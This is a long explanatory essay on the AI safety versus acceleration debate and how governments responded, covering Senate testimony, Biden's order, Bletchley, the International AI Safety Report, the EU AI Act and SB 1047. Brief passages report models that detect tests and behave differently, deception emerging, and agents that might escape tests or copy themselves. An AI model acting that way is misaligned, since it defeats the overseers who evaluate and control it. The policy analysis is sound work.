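The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI would prevent nearly all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, for example by curing ageing, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by 7.5 points, which is more than the whole 5% risk in the example. Someone with very high hopes for AI and a modest estimate of the danger can therefore reasonably oppose a long pause but accept a short one.

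The value of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. If companies waste the time, or if less careful developers overtake them, *d* could be zero or negative, even with a very high risk of extinction. A delay also prolongs other dangers that AI might help to prevent, such as pandemics. But hospitals and laboratories could still use existing AI during a pause in training frontier models, so fewer than the full 6 million lives would be lost. A commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that economic growth would still exceed 5% a year if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, because people would keep adapting it to uses such as robotics.

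Some defenders of acceleration distrust arguments about the far future, because only short-term effects are reasonably predictable. This is a fair objection to Bostrom's ten million years, but not to the calculation above, which counts only people alive today. The essay accepts AI's risks as earlier generations accepted theirs. That comparison is biased, because if an earlier gamble had ended in extinction, nobody would be around to regret it.

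### Buterin's middle position

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to combine the best of both positions in a November 2023 essay. He agreed that delaying technology usually does great harm. Life expectancy rose enormously over the twentieth century despite its wars and famines, and he thought American regulators were far too slow to approve drugs. But he regarded AI as an exception because it is a new kind of mind that could surpass people, and he took the argument from instrumental convergence seriously.

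Buterin called his alternative "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, and to favour those that spread power. The Chinese translation of a follow-up essay, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (Buterin, 2025), gives examples such as open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to misleading posts. He compares the kind of defence he wants to democratic Switzerland rather than to feudal lords in their castles.

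Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about how progress happens. He argues that the ozone layer is recovering and city air has become cleaner because people agreed to fix these problems, not because a machine of technology and capital fixed them automatically. He also distrusts safety plans that give a small group great power and rely on its wisdom. When he asked his followers whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years, they overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever monopolist he named. His followers are not a representative sample, but many of them presumably share his enthusiasm for technology.

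One objection is that smog and ozone loss developed over decades, which gave people time to respond, whereas a rogue AI might not. Defence is also hard to separate from attack, because a laboratory that can design a vaccine quickly may be able to design a pathogen too. Unlike LeCun, Buterin does not predict that the defenders will win, so he wants people to invest in defence deliberately. In an interview with him, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, advertised a programme that offered founders of defensive start-ups 12 weeks of living expenses and a possible investment of $250,000.

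By January 2025 Buterin had two proposals for AI, as ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reported. He wanted legal liability for users, deployers and developers, and the means to impose a worldwide "soft pause" that would cut available computing power by 90% to 99%. He favoured using the pause only if liability proved too weak. Large AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running, and each approval would cover either every chip or none, which would make it harder to exempt a favoured company. The scheme would still let a few institutions shut down most of the world's advanced AI. That is a considerable concession to the safety-focused position from someone who began by praising decentralisation.

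Others reject both camps entirely. A writer for Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, considers them branches of one Silicon Valley ideology that leads to authoritarianism, though the writer finds Buterin more nuanced than either.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, a month after the manifesto appeared, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. They included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and now regretted it. Altman returned within five days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted against him, left the board.

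Many people read this as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists, and Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says it helped bring e/acc into the mainstream. This reading had some basis. Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, and Altman had complained that a paper Toner co-wrote compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. OpenAI's unusual structure also gave a non-profit board control of the company and a duty to humanity rather than to investors.

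But Altman was an odd champion for accelerationists, because he had signed the statement on extinction in May. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed to replace him for a few days, had called for slower AI development, and he said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the removal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later gave examples of this breakdown, saying that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the dispute was partly about safety, because directors cannot supervise safety work without information they can trust.

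The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The labels therefore describe some participants' sympathies better than they explain the dismissal. Accelerationists nevertheless celebrated Altman's return as a victory. Safety advocates found the outcome discouraging, because a board with the legal power to stop the company's leader had failed to do so once staff and investors opposed it.

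### Little Tech and the 2024 election

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, warned against "effective acceleration" and said that breaking things was too dangerous with AI. The same month Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, announced that their firm would support candidates of any party who favoured an optimistic technological future and oppose those who wanted to restrict important technologies.

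Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda" on 5 July 2024. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and made much the same argument about regulatory capture as LeCun. But their own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was large. It had raised $7.2 billion for new funds that April and had invested in OpenAI and xAI. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta.

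Three days later the Republican Party's platform committee adopted a promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI, which among other things required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. The platform said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and promised AI development based on free speech and human flourishing. On 16 July Andreessen and Horowitz announced on their podcast that they would support Trump.

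AI was only one of their reasons. They also complained about the government's treatment of cryptocurrency and Biden's proposal to tax very rich people's unrealised investment gains. The New York Times attributed Andreessen's move towards Trump to Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires, according to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an encyclopaedia entry on the essay. But in October, Horowitz told employees that he and his wife would make a significant donation to support Kamala Harris, a friend who was running against Trump.

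The endorsement probably did not produce the promise. Trump had told a crowd in Iowa in December 2023, seven months before the two investors backed him, that he would cancel Biden's AI order, and he connected the promise to censorship. The platform's wording also reflects the Republican quarrel over free speech more than arguments about thermodynamics or the harm caused by delay. JD Vance, a former venture capitalist whom Trump chose as his running mate on 15 July, is a closer link to the investors' argument. At a Senate hearing a few days earlier, Vance had said he worried that large technology companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to obtain rules that would favour them.

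The evidence of the investors' influence is stronger after the election. In December 2024 Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as an adviser on AI, and he repealed Biden's order on his first day in office. The firm later helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws. It has not disowned the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), an episode in which the two men answer listeners' questions about the essay.

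## What governments did with the warnings in 2023

Between July and December 2023, several governments began to act on the warnings about AI. The US Senate heard from both Bengio and LeCun, Biden signed the executive order on AI that Trump later repealed, Britain held a summit on AI safety, and the European Union agreed on the terms of its AI Act. Britain's prime minister openly cited the scientists, but their influence in Washington and Brussels is harder to trace.

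### Two hearings in the Senate

Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July, a month after the Munk Debate. In his written testimony, Bengio listed four factors that governments can influence and that determine how much harm an AI system could do: who has access to it, whether it is aligned, how capable it is, and how far it can act on the world.

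He wanted licences for people and companies with access to highly capable systems, independent audits, and a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He also wanted criminal law to prohibit systems with dangerous abilities, and a treaty and a UN agency like the one for nuclear energy to set rules worldwide. For advanced systems built with methods that might give them goals of their own, such as reinforcement learning, he suggested strict rules or bans until clear evidence showed they were safe. No government adopted this last idea, and companies now rely on reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

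According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Bengio proposed one immediate step at the hearing, which was to stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models for anyone to adapt. Meta, LeCun's employer, had released Llama 2 this way a week earlier.

Amodei focused on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk with biosecurity experts, and found that AI tools could supply some of the knowledge that attackers lack, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all of it within two to three years. He asked for safety tests before release, some run by government experts, and for tighter control of the chip supply. Russell wanted a compulsory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and a power to recall systems that broke the rules.

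LeCun testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he often wrote "we" on behalf of Meta. He asked for current technology to be shared openly, both for safety and to help small firms, but accepted that not every model should be open. He also argued that by sharing its models the United States could improve them faster than its adversaries could copy them. This is doubtful, because an adversary can download an open model on the day of its release, so the American lead would depend on having better technology that had not been released.

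LeCun supported some government action. He wanted democracies to agree on common AI standards, and he welcomed work with regulators on transparency and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But he preferred to build on the voluntary commitments that Meta and six other companies had made at the White House in July. He thought they struck a reasonable balance. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing, had called the same commitments "unspecific and unenforceable".

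Bengio and LeCun told the Senate nearly the same thing about the state of the technology. Bengio said that he and LeCun thought AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning, while Hinton believed the necessary ingredients were probably already known. LeCun likewise stressed the limits of language models. They differed over what might come next. Bengio thought a breakthrough could be close, and LeCun did not discuss extinction or loss of control in his testimony.

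Blumenthal's remarks at the July hearing are the most direct evidence that the scientists affected a senator. He told the witnesses that their written testimony had reinforced people's nightmares about AI, and that he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. But he had already held two hearings on AI, and Altman had asked for licences at one of them. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, worried more about workers, children and the power of a few companies. LeCun also worries about concentrated power, but Hawley wanted to let people sue AI companies.

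In September Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan for a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it. Bengio returned to the Senate on 6 December for a forum on risk, alignment and "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and submitted another written statement. In May 2024 the senators who ran the forums recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. They left most questions about rules to other committees.

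### Biden's order

Without a new law, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. In his order of 30 October (Federal Register, 2023), he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

Companies had to describe the training and how they protected it from spies and hackers, say who held the model's weights and how they guarded those weights, and report the results of red-teaming. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether the model could help people make biological weapons, find flaws in software or influence events, and whether it could spread copies of itself. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

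Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where they were and how powerful they were. The limit for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, reaching 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity, so at 40% the job would take about a month. The government would therefore know about most machines that could cross the model threshold quickly. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

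The duty was lighter than what Bengio had requested. It did not require companies to get a licence, and a company that reported an alarming test result could still release the model. The threshold was also a crude measure of danger, because better training methods let later models do more with less computing power. Biden allowed for this by telling the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly.

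The rule resembles the register that Bengio had proposed in July, but he was repeating an idea that other researchers had already published, and the order includes no explanation for the figure of 10²⁶. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, had helped to draft the order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. If Politico's report is correct, people who shared Bengio's worries helped write the order. That is better evidence of influence than the resemblance, though it does not show that Bengio himself influenced the order.

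Biden also had reasons for the order that had little to do with the scientists. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and the frightening technology of voice cloning. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is an AI. Most of the order dealt with other subjects, including discrimination, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI. After Trump revoked it, a new order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review everything the government had done under the old one.

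### The summit at Bletchley Park

Two days after Biden signed his order, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed to a joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

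This was close to the language of the safety researchers, but the governments promised little. They did not mention extinction, and they called for "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country. A government that considered a catastrophe very unlikely could sign without changing anything, as LeCun had when he signed the Asilomar principles in 2017.

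The British government had wanted the word "catastrophic" from the start. Two weeks before the summit, Fortune (2023) published a Bloomberg report on a draft that already described the harm as "significant, even catastrophic" and attributed it to the models' "most dangerous capabilities". Negotiators softened the latter phrase to "most significant capabilities" in the final version but kept the warning of catastrophic harm.

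In a speech on 26 October, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the sentence on the risk of extinction from AI that Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others had signed in May. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. His government had also appointed Bengio to the advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of researchers set up that year. Bengio had praised the taskforce to the US Senate in July.

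Company leaders had equally direct access. Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in May, and their joint statement after the meeting mentioned existential threats. He also had national motives, since Google DeepMind is based in London and he wanted Britain to be the centre of global AI safety regulation. He treated the scientists' warning as important, but he responded with a programme of research and testing that the companies could accept, rather than the licences and bans that Bengio favoured.

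The main result was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute. Sunak turned the taskforce into the UK AI Safety Institute, and in the same week the Biden administration announced an American institute within the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, the British institute was to test advanced models, do its own safety research, and share information with other countries. It aimed to be ready for the models companies would release the following year. It had no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release, so it depended on the companies' cooperation. Still, the institutes gave governments staff who could examine models directly instead of choosing which scientist to believe.

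### The International AI Safety Report

At the end of the summit, Sunak announced that Bengio would lead an international report on the state of AI science. He had proposed the report a week earlier, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). This is the strongest link between any of the scientists and a government that year, because the British government commissioned the report, chose Bengio to chair it and has since published it.

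The interim edition came out in May 2024, just before the second summit, in Seoul, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, just before the third, in Paris. Transformer also mentions an update in October 2025, because the report's writers thought AI was changing too fast for a yearly report. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India.

Independent researchers write the report under Bengio's direction and decide what goes into it. Governments take part through an advisory panel, whose members comment on drafts. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated members for the 2026 panel, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026) press release. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the report does not need governments to approve it line by line. This protects the writers from political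 bargaining, but it also lets a government nominate a panel member and later ignore the findings.

The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts without settling them. On loss of control, the January 2025 edition reported that some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. It did not report how many experts held each view or assess whose reasons were better. The report also makes no policy recommendations. Bengio, who chairs it, keeps his own opinions separate. Speaking as a researcher and not as chair, he told Transformer that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest.

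The choice of contributors also affects whose disagreements the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) can describe. Its author list includes Hinton, Russell and Andrew Yao, who have all called for strong action against extreme risks, as well as Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, who joined LeCun in signing Mozilla's 2023 letter in favour of openness. The report therefore represents more than Bengio's side, but that side's best-known opponents, LeCun and Ng, did not help to write it.

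The 2026 edition concludes that AI is improving quickly, especially at mathematics, programming and working without supervision, but still fails at some seemingly simple tasks. Criminals use it in cyberattacks, and in 2025 an AI agent finished among the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. Several companies strengthened their safeguards that year because tests could not rule out that a new model would help a novice develop biological weapons. The tests did not confirm Amodei's forecast to the Senate, which was for roughly that period, but the companies could no longer show that it was wrong.

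Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good test result may not predict how a model will behave after release. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns, including deception, had been only theoretical until that year.

According to Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage, the writers found little evidence that malicious groups use AI to manipulate people on a large scale. They wanted more research on how much AI helps with biological weapons. They also described a hard choice over open biological tools, which can speed up drug discovery but also help an attacker. They did not say what governments should choose.

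The report cited a trend in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months. It said that if this continued, AI would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview had already reached several hours by May 2026, ahead of the report's projection. However, METR's estimate is based on a 50% success rate, a lower standard than the report used when it said AI could not reliably automate long tasks.

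The report has clearly reached governments, but there is much less evidence that it has changed what they do. Bengio himself expected the summit in India to produce only informal coordination, not a treaty.

### The letter on openness

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter that LeCun and Ng had signed. The signatories admitted that people could abuse open models but said that the same was true of closed ones. They argued that outside scrutiny makes technology safer and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. They called the idea that only tight private control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

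More than 1,800 people signed the letter. They included an investor from Andreessen Horowitz and two researchers from Mila, the institute that Bengio founded in Montreal, but also Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, who study the harms that AI already causes and want strict rules to address those harms. The signatories said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. The letter therefore defended openness but did not argue against regulation in general.

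According to The Decoder, LeCun said that calling for regulation of AI research and development implies that the people doing it are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. This misses Bengio's argument, because capable and well-meaning engineers can also be caught in a race or fail to understand what they have built.

The letter is very unlikely to have changed the Bletchley declaration, because British officials had planned to settle the wording by 25 October. It is better evidence of who was working with whom. The signatories included Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, and Arthur Mensch and Cédric O of the French AI company Mistral. In September the French government had also appointed LeCun, Mensch and O to a committee to advise it on AI. This gave LeCun formal access to the French government shortly before it tried to change Europe's AI law.

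### The European dispute over foundation models

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The draft regulated uses of AI, with the strictest rules for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit. It contained little about foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add rules for these models, and by autumn it was negotiating the final text with the member states.

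On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against such rules. They wanted developers to follow a code of conduct and publish basic information about each model, and proposed penalties only for repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Euractiv (2023), which had seen the paper, reported that the governments called this "mandatory self-regulation".

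The three governments mainly argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. LeCun makes a similar distinction when he supports rules for products but not for research. The distinction has some force, because the same model can help a doctor or a swindler, and a company that sells a medical product knows more about the patients than the model's developer does. But a small company that builds on someone else's model usually cannot inspect its training or repair a dangerous flaw. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under the governments' plan, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model inside it. The distinction also fails for the risks that worried Bengio most, because an agent can escape from a test, or thieves can steal a model, before anyone sells a product.

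Reporters and legal scholars mostly attributed the change of course to two companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Germany's government keenly supported Aleph Alpha, an AI company whose investors included SAP and Bosch. O, who had been Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022 and remained a close ally, led Mistral's lobbying from inside the company. He warned that the law could kill Mistral, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, because a young company could not afford the paperwork that a large American one could. Verfassungsblog (2023) also says that the governments acted under pressure from the two companies.

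The evidence of LeCun's influence is weaker. He agreed with the governments' main argument, he sat on the French committee with Mensch and O, and two of Mistral's founders had worked at the Meta laboratory he created. None of this shows that he shaped the paper. The French government had an obvious reason to protect Mistral whether or not it believed in catastrophic risk.

Safety advocates pushed in the other direction. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued with O on X and objected to former ministers lobbying on subjects they had once managed. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government defending the rules. Parliament had already taken its position, and its other supporters included writers and artists who wanted to know whether companies had trained models on their work. Blumenthal had told the Senate that Russell's publications and testimony had influenced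 the AI Act, but he said this while introducing Russell as a witness, so the claim is weak evidence without confirmation from Brussels.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December, after three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models, the law's term for foundation models, must keep technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

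Parliament won binding rules with fines. The three governments kept most smaller models free of the heavier duties, and companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. GPT-4 would probably have exceeded the European threshold, which is a tenth of Biden's, but Mistral's models at the time were much smaller. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Several members of Parliament complained because Mistral had presented itself as an independent European alternative to the American companies.

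The Act came into force in August 2024. A month later the Commission's new AI Office named Bengio to chair the group on technical measures to reduce systemic risk, one of the groups drafting the code of practice. He helped write the detailed guidance for duties that France, Germany and Italy had tried to keep out of the law.

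## The fight over California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

Congress passed no AI safety law after the hearings of 2023, so in 2024 the argument moved to California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. The state senate approved an early version 32 to 1 in May. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that by July Wiener was comparing the dispute to the gang war in *West Side Story*.

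### What the final bill required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Biden's executive order had the same threshold for operations but no cost test.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", and a legislator could vote for it on those grounds without believing in existential risk. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, as well as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Other harms of comparable gravity were included too.

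Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The plan had to describe when the developer would shut the model down and how it would test for critical harm, including harm from versions that other people had modified. The developer had to publish the plan, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and give the state's attorney general the full version on request.

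Before release, the developer had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The developer also had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including theft of a model or behaviour that no user had asked for. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might have qualified.

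Employees could report concerns to the attorney general or the labour commissioner without retaliation, even if the company had broken no law. Firms that rent out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, and 30% for a later violation. Because the developer's duty was to take reasonable care, a catastrophe alone would not have proved that the developer had broken the law.

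### Three developers

Some assumed prices make the thresholds easier to follow. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. It performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so a training run of *C* operations costs

$2 × *C* ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸).

A company that uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model spends about $278 million, meets both of the bill's thresholds and is subject to all of its duties. The maximum penalty for a first violation is about $28 million. A start-up that uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations spends about $69 million and has no duties under the bill.

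If the large company publishes its model's weights, others can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. The bill treated whoever did this as a developer only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A university laboratory that spends $50,000 on fine-tuning is far below both limits. A company that uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations spends about $56 million and becomes the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties.

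The cost test protected small firms, but it also weakened the bill as a safety measure. If the price of renting a chip fell to $1 an hour, a training run of just over 10²⁶ operations would cost about $69 million and fall outside the law, even though the model would be just as capable. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar figures could have risen only with inflation.

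### The scientists divide

Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders on 7 August. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They thought that AI could help people attack infrastructure or build weapons within years rather than decades, and that companies had too much to gain from speed to be trusted to keep voluntary promises. They pointed out that the bill did not require a licence or official permission to train or release a model. Bengio had asked the US Senate to require licences a year earlier, so he was supporting much less than he wanted.

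Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the deep learning boom, disagreed publicly the day before. Li (2024) argued that the bill would harm the American AI ecosystem. She wrote that developers could not foresee every use of their models and should not be liable for other people's misuse. She feared that a compulsory "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on open models that might be deleted. She thought universities would suffer most, because students learn from models they can download. She also called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

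Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, wrote in an open letter to Li, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that her account of liability did not match his understanding of the bill. Her account of the kill switch was more clearly wrong. The duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to disable a model on a student's computer. Bengio made this point on 15 August in a reply to Li that Wiener's office had helped to place in Fortune.

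On the same day, Wiener announced changes to the bill. Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, the political arm of Hendrycks's organisation. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and they would be liable for another person's misuse only if their model had materially helped. This addressed much of Li's objection about liability. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning would protect most people who modify open models. Wiener also removed the perjury penalty for false certificates and dropped a planned regulator, but kept a supervisory board and enlarged it from five members to nine.

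Andrew Ng admitted that some changes had made the bill "less bad", but no amendment could meet his main objection. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), he argued that legislators should regulate applications of AI and leave the general technology alone. He wrote that an electric motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. The bill did not require such a guarantee, however. It was also written partly for models that might plan and carry out a cyberattack, which a motor cannot do, so Ng's comparison works better for a model that only answers questions than for an agent.

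LeCun asked in June whether SB 1047 would mean the end of California's technology industry. Lovely (2024) quotes his reason in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, which was that start-ups and academic researchers depend on open models: "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." This is a better argument than the complaint that start-ups could not afford to comply, since nearly all of them were below the bill's threshold. A start-up with no duties under the bill could still lose access to free models if Meta decided that publishing them had become too risky.

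The amendments addressed only part of LeCun's objection. Before each release, Meta would still have had to judge whether somebody could remove the safeguards and cause a catastrophe, and it could not recall the weights if it judged wrongly. Bengio agreed that this would be more than a formality for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He still wanted elected governments to set the acceptable level of risk, while LeCun feared that the rule would stop the releases altogether. They understood this part of the bill in much the same way but disagreed about whether its effect was good.

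In September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill. They believed that the most powerful models might "soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for these risks (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). Hinton also signed their appeal. VentureBeat reported LeCun's reply that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI could soon do, which he attributed to inexperience, naivety and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", though inexperience cannot explain why Hinton signed. On biological weapons, the employees' forecast has held up better than LeCun's reply, given the safeguards that several companies added in 2025.

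### Where the companies stood

Ng wrote in TIME that some makers of proprietary models had "lobbied intensely" for rules that would hobble free competitors. If large firms wanted such rules to exclude rivals, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed SB 1047, because it would have complicated Meta's open releases.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose SB 1047 and support federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. Google and Meta also sent letters of concern, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. A Microsoft lobbyist told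 Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law.

Anthropic came closest of the leading laboratories to supporting the bill. Amodei said in June that regulation of this kind was premature, and in July the company offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to punish a developer whose poor safety plan had contributed to a catastrophe, but not to enforce particular precautions beforehand. Wiener accepted some of its proposals. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, supported the bill outright.

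Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill hardest, publishing an open letter that warned it would stifle open-source AI and small businesses. Lovely, who clearly sides with Wiener, accuses the firm of lying about the text, for example by claiming that developers would have to certify that nobody could use their models to cause harm. He also notes that the firm had invested in Li's start-up and that her Fortune article did not mention the investment. Fortune (2024) later put the start-up's funding at $230 million. The investment is a reason to read Li's article carefully, but it does not affect whether universities need open models.

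The theory of regulatory capture mostly fails for SB 1047. The largest companies opposed the bill even though they could easily afford to comply and it would have burdened an important rival, so critics were wrong to accuse the large laboratories of wanting it. The theory may still be right about other rules. A company can oppose a strict state law and lobby for a federal one that suits it better, and Anthropic argued in its earlier letter that published safety policies were a reasonable burden for firms rich enough to train a covered model.

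### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by about three to one, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day by 29 votes to 9, according to Senator Wiener's office. But eight Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune reported.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to its threshold. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules that were based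 on evidence of what AI systems can do and could keep pace with the technology.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said California might well need its own law if Congress did nothing.

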